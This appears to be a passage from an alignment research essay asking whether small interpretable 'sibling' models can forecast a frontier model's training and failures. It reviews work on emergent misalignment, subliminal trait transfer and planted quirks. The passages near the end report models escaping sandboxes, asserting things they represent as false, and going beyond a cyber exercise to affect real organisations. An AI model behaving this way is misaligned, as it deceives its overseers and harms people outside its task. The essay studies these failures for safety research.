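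A step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of text. A batch holds about 2.1 million tokens in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the children's-story models of Korznikov and colleagues, a batch holds 64 sequences of 256 tokens, or 16,384 tokens. After 1,000 steps, a Pythia model has trained on 128 times as much text as a children's-story model.

Matching the models by training tokens works better when both receive the same data in the same order, but a larger model usually learns more from each token. Matching by loss compares models that predict text equally well, though they may have seen very different amounts of it. Suppose an ability appears in the sibling after 40 billion tokens and in the production model after 10 billion, when each has a loss of 2.5. The production model gained the ability four times as fast as measured by tokens, but both gained it at the same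 loss. A claim that timing carries over therefore means little unless the matching method is specified.

### How much ordinary runs differ

Two dense runs with different seeds also develop differently, and we can't expect a sibling to match its production model more closely than those two runs match each other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for measuring this variation, with 50 Pythia runs covering ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the way the text is packed into batches, so the runs can't show which of the two caused a difference.

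Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of language models that differed in random seed, with five seeds at each model size. They calculated the KL divergence between two copies' next-token predictions on the same text, then averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens. The copies' predictions did not become steadily more alike during training.

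| Phase | Steps | Tokens seen | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Up to 34 million | All copies give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Up to 540 million | All copies learn how common each token is, and mostly ignore context |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Up to 4.2 billion | Copies start to use context, each in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Up to 300 billion | Larger models become more alike again |

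The loss fell throughout, even while the copies' predictions were diverging. This is possible because predictions can improve in different ways. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and at first both copies give each word 10%. Their loss is 2.30 and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one copy gives "tea" 60% and "coffee" 20%, and the other does the reverse. Both now have a loss of 1.06, but the divergence has risen to 0.44.

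In the last phase, copies of larger models reconverged faster, while copies of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Copies came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but ended up further apart on infrequent tokens than they had been at the start.

A close match between a sibling and a frontier model early in training is therefore weak evidence, because any two models may be predicting little more than word frequencies at that stage. Weight-sparse siblings are about as capable as much smaller dense models, and it was the small models that failed to reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions rather than internals, on a small sample of English text. They also caution that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still rising during the early phases and may have affected those phases.

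On broader measures, van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, and tracked the probes' accuracy across checkpoints. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. Individual answers were less stable. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs with different seeds (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. The team suspects that the early peak occurred because all the models at first gave the same wrong answers.

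Two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the loss and poor final scores. One of them, seed 3, is among the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so their results may understate how closely models of that size reconverge when training goes well. A developer that trains only one sibling would have trouble telling whether its training history was typical.

### When circuits form

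Models with similar outputs throughout training may still develop different internal parts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study of this question in language models of realistic size, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked circuits for four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured performance alone in models with up to 12 billion. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

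Models of different sizes developed abilities, and the attention heads behind them, after similar numbers of training tokens. Induction heads, for instance, formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. The similarity is only rough, since the heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task formed anywhere between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

The heads that performed particular functions changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, faded late in training just as a different head took over its role. But the steps in the John and Mary circuit stayed largely the same throughout, and the larger models used much the same steps. Tigges and colleagues concluded that circuits in small models can inform work on larger ones, but warned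 that circuits for harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might behave differently.

Later work supports the view that some broad changes happen at consistent points in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", using nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia at all 154 checkpoints. Performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints in every seed, and attention from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the others.

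Rivière and Trott also compared this model with the 410-million-parameter one. Performance in both began to improve at about the same point in training, but the heads involved were not equivalent. Some heads in the larger model still found the clarifying word when other words separated it from "lamb", or when it was a verb instead of an adjective. No head in the smaller model passed both tests. A small sibling could correctly predict when a change will happen in training and still be a poor guide to the mechanism that appears then.

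The clearest evidence of a shared overall structure comes from *Embryology of a Language Model*, in which Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer (two layers, 3 million parameters, no MLPs) from four seeds. They estimated how strongly each of its 16 attention heads supports or opposes the model's prediction of a given token by making small random changes to the head's weights and recording how the losses vary together. This gives 16 numbers for each token in context, which they used to draw a map where tokens with similar numbers lie close together.

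At the end of training, the maps of all four seeds had much the same shape, with word endings along one side and repeated sequences along the other. A fin of space tokens stuck out, arranged by how many spaces came before them. At step 900, the main seed's map hardly separated the types of token, so the text alone can't explain the final arrangement. The four seeds used different heads for induction. In two seeds, the fin's tokens broke away from the rest of the map and later rejoined it, but in the other two they never broke away. Wang and colleagues examined only the main seed closely and don't know why the others differed.

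The strongest challenge to regular timing comes from a more recent paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used all ten Pythia seeds at each of the five smaller sizes and recorded when each model first ranked the correct next token highest on a particular prompt, such as one that lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then starts again. Models of the same size learned to do this at widely varying points in training, and some small ones never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

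To test the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those the same heads had at the next checkpoint. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the model had lacked the ability mainly because it wasn't attending to the right places.

The disagreement with Tigges and colleagues probably comes partly from what each team measured. Tigges and colleagues averaged over 70 to 200 prompts per task and studied one run at each size, so they could not see differences between seeds. The effect of size is easier to reconcile, because they found that on the John and Mary task learning got faster only up to about 410 million parameters, and that the two largest models learned no faster than the one with 160 million. In practice, a single sibling's failure to gain an ability gives a developer poor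 evidence that the data doesn't teach it.

Sharing data should still help. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers trained on artificial languages learned the grammar's structure either level by level or in a single step, depending on a property of the grammar. But even with fixed data, more than one circuit may be able to perform the same task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three induction circuits that compete during training, and tracks the strength of their parts in 12 seeds of a small transformer to see which one dominates. Researchers who track only the loss could miss this competition.

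### What sparse training does to the timeline

All of these studies used dense models. The constraint that makes a sibling interpretable causes its own changes during training, and some of these could look like the model suddenly acquiring an ability.

Gao and colleagues reduce the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. They also multiply the usual learning rate by a factor that grows as the weights get sparser, in proportion to 1/√(number of nonzero weights). For a model that ends with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, the schedule is as follows.

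| Training completed | Nonzero weights | Learning-rate factor (1 when dense) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 1.02 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 49.5% | 1.1% | 9.5 |
| 50% and later | 0.1% | 32 |

Although the schedule is linear, its effect is concentrated at the end. Between 45% and 50% of training, the average neuron loses 99% of its remaining connections, while the learning-rate factor rises tenfold. If a circuit appears or disappears in this period, the schedule is the first explanation to check.

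Circuits that form very early have the opposite problem. Induction heads form within the first 2% of Pythia's training. In a sibling with the same timeline, they would form while the network was still almost entirely dense, and training would later have to rebuild them with far fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* suggests that such rebuilding is substantial, since making a trained GPT-2 sparse kept part of the original circuits and reorganised the rest. The circuit researchers find at the end of training may therefore not be the one that first gave the model the ability.

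Other design choices can also move or create transitions.

- **A scheduling bug.** Gao and colleagues discovered that their token embeddings, output weights and biases had gone from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing this seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so they left it in. Anyone who studied these models' histories without knowing about it might look for an explanation in the data.
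- **A table of word pairs.** Their models include a dense table that adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone, so the rest of the network doesn't have to learn which tokens commonly follow which. In the dense model that Wang and colleagues studied, learning common pairs was the first stage of development. A sibling with the table could pass through this stage much faster, or skip it.
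- **The number of heads.** Gao and colleagues use many small attention heads. On artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads made attention patterns easier to learn, provided each head was large enough, so the sibling's head count could shift when its abilities appear.
- **Dead neurons.** Sparse training leaves some neurons that almost never fire. Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving each neuron at least four nonzero weights. Korznikov and colleagues check every 1,000 steps and give new random weights to any neuron that fires on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. A neuron restarted late in training can then acquire a meaning quickly, which looks like the sudden discovery of a concept.

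A dense control helps here too, as long as it sees the same data in the same order. If an ability appears in both models after the same number of tokens, the constraint is unlikely to be the cause. If it appears only in the sibling, as connections become scarce, researchers can train another sibling whose schedule ends at 80% instead of 50%. The transition should come later if the schedule caused it, but at the same point as before if a particular batch of data did. Both models need several seeds, because Baherwani and colleagues' results show that timing can vary widely by chance.

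### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of how sparse and dense models develop over training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* comes closest. It trained dense and weight-sparse models under one protocol, with three seeds and the same 5-billion-token budget for supervised training, but compared circuits at selected checkpoints rather than following them over time.

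A first attempt could use the 35 sparse and dense models that Korznikov and colleagues have released with checkpoints at every 10% of training. The fairest comparison would be among the five models with 8,192 neurons per layer, which differ only in how many of those neurons can fire at once. One of the paper's examples would make a good test case. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a sparse model predicts "eat" using a circuit of 11 neurons, one of which represents hunger. Researchers could find the checkpoint at which each of these neurons takes on its final role and see whether the dense model's probability of "eat" rises at the same time.

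This would be only a rough test. The checkpoints are 30,000 steps apart, or about 490 million tokens. Pythia's first two phases would be almost over before the first saved checkpoint after the start if measured in tokens, and all three early phases would be if measured in steps. Training also restarts dead neurons 30 times between consecutive checkpoints. Each model has only one seed, but the models are small, so retraining a few with new seeds and saving more early checkpoints would take little compute. Pythia's schedule, which saves at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, would be a good one to follow.

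### Predicting a change in advance

If a sibling has captured the production model's development, researchers should be able to use it to predict a change in the production model before they look for it. This is a stronger test than comparing the two histories afterward, when it is easy to find some checkpoint at which they look alike.

Existing attempts fall short of this. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread, to sort checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two failed runs left this sequence long before their scores fell. States learned from models of 31 to 160 million parameters accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final scores among the ten 410-million-parameter runs. But the team fitted this relationship to the same ten runs, and the two failures supplied most of the variation.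 The fit also became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to be much use as a forecast.

A stronger test would go as follows.

1. Choose several abilities or failures, and define for each the prompts, the score and the threshold at which it counts as present.
2. Find when each one appears in several seeds of the sibling and of its dense control. Use the spread between seeds to set the width of the predicted window.
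3. Choose a clock, tokens or loss, and translate the window into the production model's training run.
4. Add a prediction about mechanism. For example, if the sibling starts to track a variable's type only once a head copies the variable's name, predict that a head of this kind will form in the production model just before the ability appears.
5. Record all of this where nobody can change it, and have someone else score the production model's checkpoints.

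The prediction also has to beat simpler ones. Tigges and colleagues note that their results fit a theory in which models learn tasks in order of how often they are useful in the training data. If ranking the abilities by frequency gives the right order, the sibling's predicted order adds nothing. The dense control is even harder to beat, because it costs far less to train and may be just as good at predicting when an ability will appear. The sibling can still add a prediction about mechanism. Researchers can test this with Baherwani and colleagues' method, by taking the checkpoint from just before the change, imposing the attention patterns that the sibling's circuit requires, and seeing whether the ability appears early.

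A developer can test failures in the same way. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit implies that a model that counts by averaging will learn to close short nested lists before long ones. A finished frontier model may close both correctly, but a checkpoint with the same loss as the sibling might still fail on the long ones. To find out, the developer needs checkpoints from that part of the run, so it should make the prediction before training the production model and save checkpoints more often around the predicted window.

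## Testing whether failures carry over

The clearest case of a failure carrying over from a sparse model to dense ones is a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket-counting circuit. The circuit averages over the whole text, so the sparse model closes long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake, so Gao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of weight-sparse models.

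Studying a sibling can therefore expose a failure in a dense model. But the evidence is one failure on one task, in small models trained only on Python. Gao and colleagues report the transfer only for long lists, not for their other attack, which puts extra opening brackets in a comment. It is also unclear why the dense models failed, and the reason affects which other models we should expect to fail.

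### Four reasons for a shared failure

| Cause | Where the failure should appear | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or the task itself | In models of any design that learn from similar data | Change the data and keep the design |
| Architecture | In models of the same design, even with different data | Change the design and keep the data |
| Shared starting weights | In models that developers trained further from the same original | Start again from different weights |
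| Capability | Only above, or only below, some level of ability | Compare models of several sizes |

A sibling shares the production model's data and usually much of its architecture, but it rarely shares the starting weights and is almost always less capable. Failures that come from the data are therefore the most likely to carry over, though several causes can combine to produce a failure.

The long-list mistake could come from the data, if long nested lists are rare in the training code, or from the architecture, since any attention head that averages over the text gives each token less weight as the text grows. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by placing a short nested list after many lines of code that contain no brackets. The extra lines should do as much harm as extra list items if the dense model averages over the whole text, but little harm if long lists were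 just too rare in the training code. Neither result would show whether the mistake persists in more capable models, since Gao and colleagues matched the models on capability.

### Emergent misalignment across model families

Emergent misalignment is a more serious failure, and researchers have reproduced it in many models. It occurs when fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on a narrow kind of harmful example makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

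Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 13 datasets with the same settings and tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the content of the answers caused the misbehaviour.

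For each kind of misbehaviour, the team measured how much of the possible increase had occurred:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves on 20% of questions before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
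| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Seven of the eight models became noticeably worse, as expected if the data is the main cause. The decline had no clear relation to model size. The two Gemma 3 models scored almost the same despite a threefold difference in size, which is encouraging for research on small siblings. But the newer Gemma 4 model had a much smaller average shift, so a sibling could easily mislead researchers about how susceptible its production model is. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect worse answers in general.

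The deception figures are easy to misread because the models already scored between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning. For a model that starts at 60%, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to 77%.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B could come from its architecture or from the way the team trained it. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA did not train the component that replaces it in the other 48. LoRA would also cause a problem in a sparse sibling, because its additions are dense and would fill in the zeros that make the sibling readable. Researchers would have to fine-tune the sibling in a way that keeps the zeros, and use the same method on a dense control. None of the studies of emergent misalignment described here included a weight-sparse model.

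Two models can also misbehave at the same overall rate but in different ways. Most earlier studies reported one rate, based on eight open-ended questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in their shift on at least one of the eight behaviours. A developer should therefore compare a sibling with the production model one behaviour at a time.

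### Whether misaligned models share an internal direction

If models become misaligned through the same internal change, researchers could find that change in a sibling and then look for it in the production model. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that something like this happens. They computed a direction in a model's activation space by taking the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. This direction was very similar across versions of one model fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

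Some of the parts involved also match. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 heads to do so.

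The team then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the top heads clearly mattered more than random ones. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transferred output had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving copy's own output.

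All three copies began as the same model, and all three datasets were advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the match can disappear when the data takes another form. In versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

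Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to whatever the original model represents as similar to the harmful training data. They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. Prompts closer to that average tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They picked the best layer for each combination, which somewhat overstates the relationship, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

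Before using a sibling to study emergent misalignment, developers can check whether it and the production model represent the same prompts as close to the harmful data. The check requires no fine-tuning. If the sibling represents a question about money as close to bad medical advice and the production model does not, the sibling will probably be a poor guide to where misbehaviour spreads in the production model.

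The evidence for a shared direction is weaker still across model families. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same insecure code. The study measured misbehaviour narrowly, by counting how many of 115 questions unrelated to programming the model answered with code or references to insecure code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by 21 to 51, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models.

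Syed then used learned linear maps to translate directions from one family to another. In 6 of the 12 possible pairings, the translated direction reduced the number of misbehaving answers by 13 to 46. Qwen's direction, for example, lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33. But random directions or directions at right angles to the translated one worked about as well, so the reduction isn't evidence that the two models share a direction.

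Syed points out that Jiralerspong and Bricken used no controls of this kind when they carried a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen. Their result is harder to dismiss, however, because the translated direction produced a specific behaviour in Qwen, and a random disturbance is much more likely to disrupt a behaviour than to create one. Repeats of the experiment should still include random directions.

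The same harmful data can cause broad misbehaviour in quite different models, but the evidence for a common internal cause comes from models with the same starting weights and similar data. A sibling trained from scratch might show that a dataset is dangerous, but researchers shouldn't expect its misalignment direction to work in the production model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

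Starting weights matter even more in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A copy of the same model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student were different models.

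Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute this to a direction in the teacher's activations. The instruction to love owls shifts the activations in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write such numbers acquires a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also produces a preference for owls. When the team removed the direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. In a different model, the shift that best explains the numbers may have no connection with owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point for the preference to pass between them.

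Newer results contradict the strict version of this claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and found some transfer under every condition they tried. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

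| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

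In Pythia, much of the effect was already gone when two models shared their random starting weights but saw the data in a different order. In OLMo models trained on different text, 37% of students were affected whether or not the models shared starting weights. Transfer is strongest when both models start fine-tuning from the same trained model, which isn't possible for a sibling with a new architecture. The percentages also depend on the training settings the team tried, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much fine-tuning that the students became worse at predicting text.

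This could affect developers who train new models on text written by older ones. If the production model descends from an older model with an unwanted trait, the trait may pass to it through text that looks harmless. A sibling trained from scratch on the same text would probably acquire the trait weakly or not at all. A developer could check by fine-tuning an unmodified copy of the older model on the text and seeing whether the trait appears.

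A tied sibling is in a different position, because it learns from the production model's probabilities and not just from text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer came from the higher probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the team left those names out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though a student that was the same model as its teacher still acquired some of the preference.

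The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. This is discouraging for small siblings, because a sibling learning from a frontier model would also be a small student with a large teacher.

The training text also affects how strongly failures carry over. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how misalignment passes from Qwen and Llama teachers to students trained on their output probabilities. The transfer was strongest when a model from the teacher's family had written the training text, but it was still substantial with text from other models. A developer who wants a tied sibling to copy the production model's faults should therefore train the sibling partly on text that the production model wrote.

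### Why planted failures can mislead

Siblings are meant to show failures that arise naturally, but researchers may not want to wait for one. They could instead plant a failure in a sibling and study how it works, as they do with model organisms. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) gives reason to doubt that a planted failure looks the same inside the model as a natural one.

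They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each quirk in several ways. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that described the quirk, and others from pairs of answers in which the preferred one showed it (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The most realistic method added the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers originally used to train the model.

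The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of each other. They then tried to discover the quirk from the models' activations. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

How easily the tools found a quirk depended on the quirk, the training method, the architecture and the source of the training data. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to find. Diluting the training data with unrelated text, which should make the result more like that of normal training, helped the oracle in two of eight comparisons, hindered it in two and made little difference in the other four. The random order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake quirk, the only one tested.

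The realistic method and distillation often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. In distillation, the team trained 96 students with a different architecture from their teacher's to learn the quirk from its answers. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. The rate fell to 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned from preference pairs.

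Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of planting a quirk leave an extra trace, because the training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model trained on the teacher model's ordinary answers does not pick up that style. If they are right, researchers who find a planted quirk may partly be detecting how it was planted.

Suppose researchers teach a sparse sibling to deceive by training it on example conversations, and find a compact circuit that produces the deception. A production model that learned to deceive during normal training might deceive equally often without such a circuit, so equal rates of deception wouldn't show that the explanation carries over. Researchers could induce the same failure by several methods, including introducing it at the stage of training where they think it would arise naturally, and keep only the parts of the explanation that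 hold for all of them.

The results for distilled students also matter for tied siblings, since both learn by copying another model. A sibling could reproduce a failure faithfully but store it in a form that is hard to recognise. The constraint that makes a sibling readable might prevent this, but Szablewski and colleagues tested only dense models. These models were also small and had harmless quirks, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to deception in a large model.

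### How much close relatives differ

Even successive models from one developer can behave differently. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Anyone who had judged the new model by an earlier one would have overestimated this risk.

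Newer models are not always better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it represents as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A developer therefore can't expect one overall safety rating for a related model to hold for each kind of failure.

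These models probably have far more in common with one another than a sparse sibling would have with any of them. A sibling could still show that a certain kind of training tends to produce sandbox escapes, but the developer has to measure how often they happen in the production model itself. That measurement also has to specify which safeguards are deployed with the model, since a sibling can't stand in for those. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

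### Failures that need more ability

Some failures can't appear in a sibling because it isn't capable enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A sibling at the level of GPT-2 couldn't do this, whatever its tendencies, because it couldn't carry out the task.

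Failures of this kind can appear suddenly as models improve. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the intrusion about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in about 60% of attempts (0.95^10). Both models could be equally inclined to try, but tests that count only completed intrusions would almost never detect that inclination in the weaker one.

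Inclinations can also change with size, and not always in the same direction. In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that agreement with a stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly on political questions. False answers fell from 53% to 12%, and risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. Researchers relying on a small sibling would have underestimated how often the largest model agrees with a stated view and overestimated how often it gives false answers.

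Developers already reason from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer models. It also lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. This limitation is more serious for interpretable siblings, because the gap in ability between a sibling and a frontier model is usually much larger than the gap between one production model and the next.

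Training several siblings of different sizes would at least show how the failure rate changes with size. Sparse training is expensive, which limits how many siblings a developer can train, but cheaper dense controls can extend the range of sizes. If the rate is flat across sizes, that is some reason to expect a similar rate in the production model. If it rises or falls steeply, any estimate for the production model depends on the trend continuing well beyond the largest model tested.

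Researchers can also separate the inclination from the ability by making the misbehavior easy to carry out. They could put a password in a sibling's instructions, tell it not to use the password, and give it a task that the password would make easier. Using the password takes one step, so the sibling doesn't need the skill to break into a network. If it uses the password more often than a control whose instructions contain no such rule, the most likely reason is that it failed to understand the rule. The comparison is therefore useful only once the sibling reliably follows similar rules when it gains nothing by breaking them. Current weight-sparse models, trained only to continue Python code or simple stories, are far from able to do this.

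## What sibling evidence can support in a safety case

Whatever researchers learn from a sibling, someone eventually has to decide whether to deploy the production model. Developers are starting to set out their reasons in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Several AI companies have committed to producing them, or similar documents, for models that cross certain capability thresholds, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

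### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. It uses "argument" to mean the reasoning that links a claim to narrower claims or to evidence. Three kinds of argument matter here.

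- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. Goemans and colleagues split cyber risk into known and novel kinds of attack.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. They replace "the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" with "the model fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks".
- **Evidence incorporation** explains why a particular result supports a claim.

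Each step may need a side-claim to justify it, such as the claim that the tasks represent real vulnerability research. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template for placing evidence under the claim about novel attacks without an argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake by placing a sibling's circuit diagram directly under a claim about the production model.

Sibling evidence should enter a safety case through a substitution, which replaces a claim about the production model with one about the sibling. For example, "the sibling's refusals depend on signal S" can replace "the production model's refusals depend on signal S", with the side-claim that both models refuse by the same mechanism. Experiments on the sibling alone can support the replacement claim but not the side-claim.

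*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four categories, which it compares to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | Use of a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | None, since the sibling is usually the weaker model |
| Control | Is in jail | Slight; it may suggest what a monitor should look for |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | The main use |
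| Deference | Is no threat, according to the head of security | None |

In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute judged that capability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because models lacked the necessary abilities. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. Mythos 5 affected real organisations during a cyber exercise, so developers of such models need other arguments.

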